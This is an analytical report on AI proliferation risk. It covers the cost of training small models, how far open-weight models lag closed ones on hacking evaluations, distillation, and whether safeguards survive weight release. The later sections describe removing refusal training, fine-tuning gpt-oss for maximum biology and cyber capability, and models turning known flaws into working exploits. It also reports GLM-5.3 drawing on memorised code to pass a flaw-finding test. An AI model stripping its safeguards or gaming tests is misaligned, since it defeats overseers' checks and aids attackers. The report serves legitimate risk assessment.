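Vergnes lists a nanochat model with about 561 million parameters and 11.2 billion training tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^19 operations, which agrees with the figure of about 4 × 10^19 for the $100 version in *nanochat*, a product listing on hunted.space.

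In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure is about 2.7 million times the number nanochat took. If the nanochat run takes three hours, the same server would need roughly 900 years to perform 10^26 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost of the run | How many times larger 10^26 is |
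|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | 0.56 billion | 11.2 billion | 3.8 × 10^19 | about $100 | 2.7 million |
| Vergnes's model | 3.8 billion | 65.3 billion | 1.5 × 10^21 | $998 | 66,000 |
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 × 10^22 | $6,900 | 6,000 |

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University set out to make training affordable for poor laboratories. They used gaming GPUs, which they estimated cost them $0.31 an hour each, against $4 to rent an H200, a data-centre chip. Their best model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older small model from Alibaba, and they published the data, code and weights. They estimated that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, a somewhat larger model whose recipe was already public, would cost $719,000. Before Puro-2B, then, a small laboratory could read how to train such a model but often could not afford to.

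The $6,900 covers one run of the finished recipe. It excludes collecting and preparing the data, the experiments that led to the recipe, failed runs, fine-tuning, storage, networking and salaries. The group also needed 96 GPUs for the second stage, and an investment firm supplied some of the computing. Puro-2B is good evidence that a university team can now do this work cheaply, but much weaker evidence that a person working alone could.

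If costs rose in proportion to computing, 10^26 operations would cost about $66 million at Vergnes's price and $41 million at Puro-2B's. The lower figure is hypothetical, because gaming GPUs have too little memory and exchange data too slowly to train the largest models.

Developers also need computing for much more than the final training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that went on serving customers, and presumably a good deal on experiments. A team that can run thousands of experiments is more likely to find a better method than a team that can run ten. This helps explain why Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability but still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource".

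### How quickly the cost is falling

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing needed for a given ability would fall 10,000-fold in about five years.

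Other estimates are lower. Karpathy's GPT-2 figures imply that the cost of matching that model has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold fall takes ten years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (plausible range 5.3 to 13 months), which is about a 2.7-fold gain a year.

These estimates measure different things. Karpathy tracks the price of one old and modest ability, so his figure includes changes in chip prices and in how well software uses the chips. Comparisons among leading models depend heavily on which models the researchers include. If the first model to reach some ability wasted computing power, the next one will seem much more efficient even if its methods are ordinary.

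Another measure comes from a public contest to train a small model on eight H100 GPUs, as fast as possible, until it predicts text as well as GPT-2. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that nearly 100 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds, a rate of nearly sixfold a year. In October 2026 Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds. His program builds a large table of which tokens followed each short sequence in the training data, then gives the model the most likely ones as hints. The hints work very well on quotations and common phrases, but it is less clear that they would make a model better at solving a new problem. His record is therefore weaker evidence about the cost of useful abilities than the earlier ones are.

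Gains on small models also may not carry over to large ones. The startup Magic used the contest to evaluate ideas quickly, but found that many things that improve tiny models don't improve big ones (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). Conversely, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small runs and become more valuable as runs grow. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Someone training at nanochat's scale would therefore gain less from the leading laboratories' methods than the overall rate of progress suggests.

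With those cautions, the two rates give a rough idea of when today's small budgets might buy what takes 10^26 operations now.

| Budget | Fall in computing needed | At sixfold a year | At 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, $6,900 | 6,000-fold | 5 years | 9 years |
| Vergnes, $998 | 66,000-fold | 6 years | 12 years |
| nanochat, $100 | 2.7 million-fold | 8 years | 16 years |

The table assumes that progress continues at a steady rate, that the new methods become public, and that they work in small runs. If chips keep getting cheaper, the times at the sixfold rate would be shorter. If the best methods stay secret or only help large runs, all the times would be longer. Better models will also exist by then, and an attacker would usually find it easier to download one than to train a copy of a 2026 model.

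### What publication adds

Published papers let any developer use some of the most valuable methods without having to discover them. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers made huge gains by adopting the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and 2018. In 2022 researchers published a correction to a mistaken rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it trains on.

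Published methods can reach students quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had improved R1's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. By June, a CS336 assignment had students use reinforcement learning to train models to reason about maths. The exercise teaches the general method but does not reproduce R1, whose ability also depended on a very large, expensive model that DeepSeek had already trained.

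It is hard to tell how quickly outsiders could have matched R1 from the paper alone. DeepSeek also published the weights, so developers who released a strong model soon afterwards may have fine-tuned or distilled R1 instead of reproducing its training method.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with numbers in a compact 8-bit format, and avoided much of the loss in accuracy by adjusting the scale separately for small blocks of numbers. Luo and colleagues adapted this technique to gaming GPUs for Puro-2B. After allowing for a slight loss of quality, they calculated that it made training about 1.34 times as efficient. Because DeepSeek had published the technique, they didn't have to invent it, but they still had to make it run on different hardware.

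Leading companies keep much of their newer knowledge private. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively. Competitors can learn from the figures that efficient training is possible, which may encourage them, but not how to do it.

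In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had good reason to remove too much, so the missing details were not necessarily all valuable. But the removals suggest that papers and courses don't already contain everything a competitor needs.

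Secrecy may only delay others, because they can make similar discoveries themselves. Magic reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less computing, for around $500,000, and that a run costing about $4 million then did better than every public base model it tested. It attributes this to tens of separate changes to the model's design, training and data. The comparison measures how well models predict text before fine-tuning, and Magic deliberately favoured subjects such as programming, so the results don't show that Magic has a better finished assistant. They do suggest that a startup without a huge data centre can find large savings itself.

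These savings also make published methods more dangerous if the plan for controlling AI is to monitor large data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to a proposal called Plan A, whose reasoning was that publishing algorithmic progress would be safe because governments would monitor every group of computers big enough to exploit it. If leading models need less computing than outsiders thought, unmonitored computers could be enough to exploit that progress sooner. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so its strongest ones may have used more computing.

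### Practical skill and coding agents

Magic's account shows why published methods are not enough to build a large model. Its early attempts to scale up training "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The team had to find bugs, make its infrastructure stable and learn how to change the settings as the model grew before its better ideas were of much use. A textbook can teach some of this, but an engineer who has seen several runs fail has tacit knowledge that a beginner lacks, and is more likely to recognise the next failure early.

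Luo and colleagues had to change the software that controls their gaming GPUs so that the cards could exchange data faster. They described one change but withheld details of another because of its licence terms. Others can still train the model with the standard software, but their machines will communicate more slowly. So even an unusually open recipe can leave readers some engineering to work out.

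Preparing data takes skill too. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Cristi Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project to train a 340-million-parameter model only on texts from before 1900. The project cost about $80, but Constantin worked on it every day for three months. He spent most of that time processing the texts, and many of the approaches he tried failed.

Constantin had AI models write part of his code, which suggests that coding agents can already replace some of what a course teaches. A learner no longer has to remember how every library works and can ask an agent to explain an error. But Constantin checked every function himself and says he understands what each file does. His project shows that an agent can help a capable enthusiast finish, but not whether someone who couldn't check the code would have succeeded.

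Agents may eventually supply much more of the skill needed to build a model. McCandlish expects AI to take on more algorithmic research, which could speed up progress even without much larger training runs. An agent that could plan experiments, notice a failing run and repair it would reduce the need for courses and experienced colleagues. Restricting courses would then do less to keep people from building models (a later section covers proposals to restrict teaching and research).

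The same agents also help experts. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. An agent that designs a good experiment is more useful to a company that can run it on thousands of GPUs. Agents could therefore help novices build more capable models while leaving them just as far behind experts.

### A lone novice or a funded team

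A novice probably learns the most from teaching material, because an experienced team already knows most of what is in it. But published research adds more to the team's ability to build a powerful model. Suppose a new paper halves the computing needed for training at every scale. A person with $1,000 could then train a model that used to cost $2,000, which would still be very weak, while a team with $4 million could train one that used to cost $8 million. The difference is greater in Davidson's example, where the individual's budget would go only 1.1 times as far and a sufficiently large developer's would go four times as far.

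Teams with good engineers and some money but no access to a leading company's secrets probably benefit most from open publication. Magic and the Tsinghua group both fit this description, as would a government that wanted its own model, or possibly a rich criminal organisation that could hire specialists. Open courses also help such groups indirectly, by increasing the number of people they can recruit.

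An individual who wants to cause harm has little reason to train a model from scratch. Vergnes spent $998 to train a model somewhat better than GPT-2, and the same money would rent a great deal of time on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Courses matter more to misuse by small groups when they teach people to fine-tune an already published model.

There is little evidence about novices. Vergnes and Constantin could already program, and they finished their projects and chose to write about them, while people who gave up mostly left no record. The costs of successful runs are little help in estimating how many attempts fail. There is even less evidence on how capable a model someone with no technical training could build with a coding agent, and the agents have improved so quickly that year-old results would be a poor guide.

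## How soon downloadable models match closed ones

Attackers can download models instead of training them, so the danger from small groups depends heavily on how long open-weight models take to match a capability after a closed model reaches it. Most recent estimates of this lag fall between three and ten months. They vary mainly because testers choose different tasks and count from different dates.

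To measure the lag, a tester finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June 2026 with Artificial Analysis's general index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. This lag doesn't measure how much weaker GLM-5.2 was than the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

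### The British study of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI considered candidates for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when each was released.

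AISI gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. It sorted the tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

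AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

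AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking when it came out, so V4-Pro lagged by at least seven months on that test.

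However, the open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so real costs may differ. An attacker could make about 70 attempts at the network attack with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

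AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such simulations, and they contain no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The results cover only hacking, so they do not show the lag in biology or other fields.

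### Kimi K3 and the leading American models

AISI's comparison covered closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave an early indication on 23 July, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. UK AISI carried out the evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The evaluation relied partly on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a known flaw, and the model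 tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the last stage, which gives an attacker control of the target. The US models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

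On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

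The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the US models, so the comparison measures what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench.

### Tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later. According to the company, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. In a government evaluation, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

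In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen attack scenarios with several dependent stages at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) take this to show that GLM-5.3 has the ability they first saw in Mythos Preview five months earlier.

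NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading US systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months, using a hacking index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Much of the difference may come from the date used to measure the gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They count back from October, when the best closed models scored 171, which gives six to seven months. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives four to five. They also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

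There is less evidence about DeepSeek's newer V4.1. V4.1 Flash scores one point above GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but that index does not measure hacking specifically.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla also estimated a four-month lag for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

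### Short tasks and long ones

A single figure for the lag can hide large differences between tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
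|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school maths | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes reported software bugs | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrites whole programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turns a flaw into a working attack | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

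Every model scores close to 100% on the maths test, so it can no longer show which is better. PortBench tasks take much longer, and CAISI has never published them, so no developer could have trained on the answers. GLM-5.2 scores about half as much as the closed models on PortBench.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step of an attack right 99% of the time and another 95%. If the attack has 32 steps and any mistake ends it, the first model succeeds in about 72% of attempts (0.99^32) and the second in about 19% (0.95^32). Real models can often recover from a mistake, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but models also differ in how well they recover. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but never finished one, while Kimi K3 kept track of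 its progress and worked around setbacks.

Z.ai's timed test of GLM-5.3 shows the same pattern. In the first two hours, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 181. In the next four hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more and Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

Public tests also tend to overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Its method can overstate the lag. According to the analysis, it records a gap whenever an open model first passes a score that a closed model passed earlier, so a strong open model that passes an old score by a wide margin is still counted as having the full delay. But this problem should affect public and private tests alike, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

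Familiarity with the test material is a more likely cause. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on a test in which Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, so it makes scores for both kinds of model less reliable without necessarily changing the lag between them.

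The same online analysis found the smallest lag around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, but the comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's usefulness from its benchmark lag.

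### How distillation shortens the lag

Distillation is one way to catch up quickly. The developer of the weaker model (the "student") collects many requests in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming problems. It sends them to a stronger model (the "teacher") through the teacher's ordinary paid service and saves the answers, including any reasoning and any commands the teacher issued. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and then fine-tunes the student to reproduce the rest.

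In this last stage, the training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the following quantity, summed over every token in the saved answers:

loss = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

The loss is 2.3 (using natural logarithms) if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 10%, and 0.2 if it gave 80%. After enough examples, the student tends to solve such problems the way the teacher did.

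Distillation saves work because the student model doesn't have to discover the solutions itself. Suppose a student can solve a type of problem once in 1,000 tries. To learn from its own successes, it would need about 1,000 attempts for each one. A teacher that succeeds half the time supplies a good example about every two attempts. The developer still needs a capable base model, though, and can't start until it has access to the teacher. A company that keeps a model to itself, or sells it only to vetted customers, therefore delays distillation as well as misuse.

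There is much less evidence on how much of today's short lag distillation explains. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls, which would be another explanation for the model's strength. Neither distillation accusation included an estimate of how many months distillation saved.

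According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's uneven scores indirectly support Kratsios's claim. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see many examples of ordinary programming and few of attacks. It could then do well in general and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. But a company that had not trained its model much on hacking would get the same result.

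GLM-5.3 is some evidence that developers can catch up in ways other than distillation. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is everything a developer does after the main training run, which could include distillation. But eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company credited reinforcement learning in artificial practice environments, where a model learns from its own successes. The improvement was large in the area where closed services give away least. If Z.ai's account is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag by less than the accusations imply.

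### What a few months are worth

One can convert a lag into a difference in ability using the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR reported in November 2026 that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that rate, a lag of L months divides the length by 2^(L/3.6), which is 2.2 for four months and 3.8 for seven. If the best closed model can do a 24-hour task half the time, an open-weight model four to seven months behind can do a task of about 6 to 11 hours half the time.

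Researchers have measured slower growth in AI hacking capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the doubling time at roughly eight months at most. A later study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Doubling time | Four months behind | Seven months behind |
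|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (software) | 2.2 times shorter | 3.8 times shorter |
| 5.7 months (hacking, Lyptus) | 1.6 times shorter | 2.3 times shorter |
| 8 months (hacking, AISI) | 1.4 times shorter | 1.8 times shorter |

A shrinking lag need not mean that open-weight models are getting closer in ability. If the length of the tasks that the best closed models can handle doubles every eight months, an open-weight model eight months behind handles tasks half as long. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, a model four months behind handles tasks slightly less than half as long. Defenders would then have four months to prepare instead of eight, even though the gap in ability had hardly changed.

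The calculation is only a rough guide to real attacks. METR's measure is based on tasks that a model completes half the time, but an attacker may accept a much lower success rate. A model that succeeds against one target in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding against at least one of ten similar targets, if the attempts are independent. But real networks have defenders, and a failed attempt can alert them.

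Using more tokens can also make up for an older model. The Lyptus study found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 10.5 hours when allowed ten million tokens, up from 3.1 hours with two million. At the study's rate of progress, a gain of this size would otherwise take about ten months, which is longer than its 5.7-month estimate of the open-weight lag. Cheap open-weight models make it easier to use more tokens, although GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 shows that more tokens do not always help.

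Some attacks don't require the best available model. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was months behind GPT-6 Astra, but that gap would not have protected users of those versions.

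### Who can run the models

The lag is usually measured between release dates, but people can use a new open-weight model only if they have a machine with enough memory to hold it. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers can store parameters in fewer bits to save memory, usually with some loss of accuracy. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, half the size of the 16-bit original, and confirmed on two benchmarks that the reduction did not noticeably lower the scores.

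| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Typical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small phone model | 1 billion | 0.5 GB at 4 bits | Smartphone |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB at 4 bits | Powerful desktop |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB at 8 bits | Server with eight H200 GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB as published | About twenty H100 GPUs |

These are minimum figures, because the machine also needs memory for the text the model is working on. A mixture-of-experts design does not reduce them, because each token may need different parameters, so all of them must be in memory.

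Few individuals own a server with eight H200s, but renting one costs about $32 an hour, based on the Tsinghua team's estimate of $4 an hour per chip. For occasional use, paying a hosting company per token is cheaper still. Money is therefore a weak barrier to using the strongest open-weight models, but a stronger one to using them privately for long periods, since renting that server for a year would cost about $280,000. A hosting company can also watch for abuse and close accounts, if it chooses to.

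Models that run on a personal computer avoid the cost and the supervision, but they take longer to match closed ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this delay at a year or less for models that fit on a consumer GPU. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, a model twelve months behind would handle tasks about a tenth as long as those the best closed model can handle.

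The delay is different again for people whom closed services would refuse. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, so a criminal could not simply have bought access to it in April. Such a person may have first gained practical access to comparable abilities in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

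## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

An open-weight release such as GLM-5.3 would be less dangerous if the model's safeguards stayed in place after download. Most do not, and researchers have tested the more promising ones only on small models.

### What remains after download

Safeguards around a model, such as filters and account bans, depend on the developer's control of the service. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of the field.

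Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests. They can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that its answers are of little use for causing harm even when it doesn't refuse.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer's service | Gone, unless a hosting company has its own |
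| Filters on questions and answers | Software around the model | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Refusal training | The weights | Present at first, but easy to remove |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Remains until someone supplies the knowledge |

The UK AI Security Institute says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that published filters are still of some use. They can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users and reduce the work for companies that build products on the model.

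Removing trained refusals is quick and cheap. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared. One explanation, reported in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that refusal training often puts a behavioural "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact.

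### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests is a poor guide to what people could do with its weights. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company removed the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

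OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the study's two questions. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High" risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

For biology, the researchers gave the model specialist data and trained it to use a web browser. The modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so these results suggested that the modified gpt-oss was also below High.

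The comparison with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba was closer. On most of the biology tests, at least one already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. The exception was a new test of troubleshooting real laboratory procedures, on which gpt-oss clearly beat all three even before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

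For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, then tested it on professional-level puzzles it had not seen and on simulated networks. The training made little difference. The model still scored below o3 on the puzzles, and neither model could complete any of the network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

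OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the modified model did not reach High in either domain, which contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model by its own framework, without outside oversight, and against rival models that keep improving.

The study could not establish the worst that anyone could do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple and that most of their tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Even a very thorough study in 2025 could not have established the worst case, because an attacker can apply methods invented years later to the same weights.

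Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since gpt-oss. Kimi K3, for example, once completed an entire simulated attack on a company network. In OpenAI's tests, which used different simulations, gpt-oss never did this without hints. The newer models make gpt-oss less of a concern, but each of them needs its own worst-case study.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to make a model less useful to attackers by removing dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with text related to biological threats. Their software searched every document for a list of suspicious terms and accepted those with fewer than two, over 90% of the total. A small language model then filtered the rest, using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second stage and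 discarded every document the search flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. To avoid working with dangerous information, they tested the models on related but fairly harmless biology. In the harder version of the test, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

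They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand.

This is a large improvement, but the computing is still cheap. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or about $140 at the Tsinghua team's estimate of $4 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the greater obstacle. The documents and test questions they used, which are much less sensitive than real weapons information, cost another group over $200,000 to produce. Filtering would therefore hinder a lone novice far more than a government or a rich organisation that can hire specialists. The protection would also weaken for everyone if one capable group retrained the model and shared the result.

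Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models could answer well. Adding a technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this. But no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

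Search tools make this limitation more important, because a model can look up information left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person able to find the information could read it without the model's help. But a model might explain a paper that its user could not understand. However, experts find and judge sources better than novices do, and a model trained without material on a subject may have the same disadvantage as a novice. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

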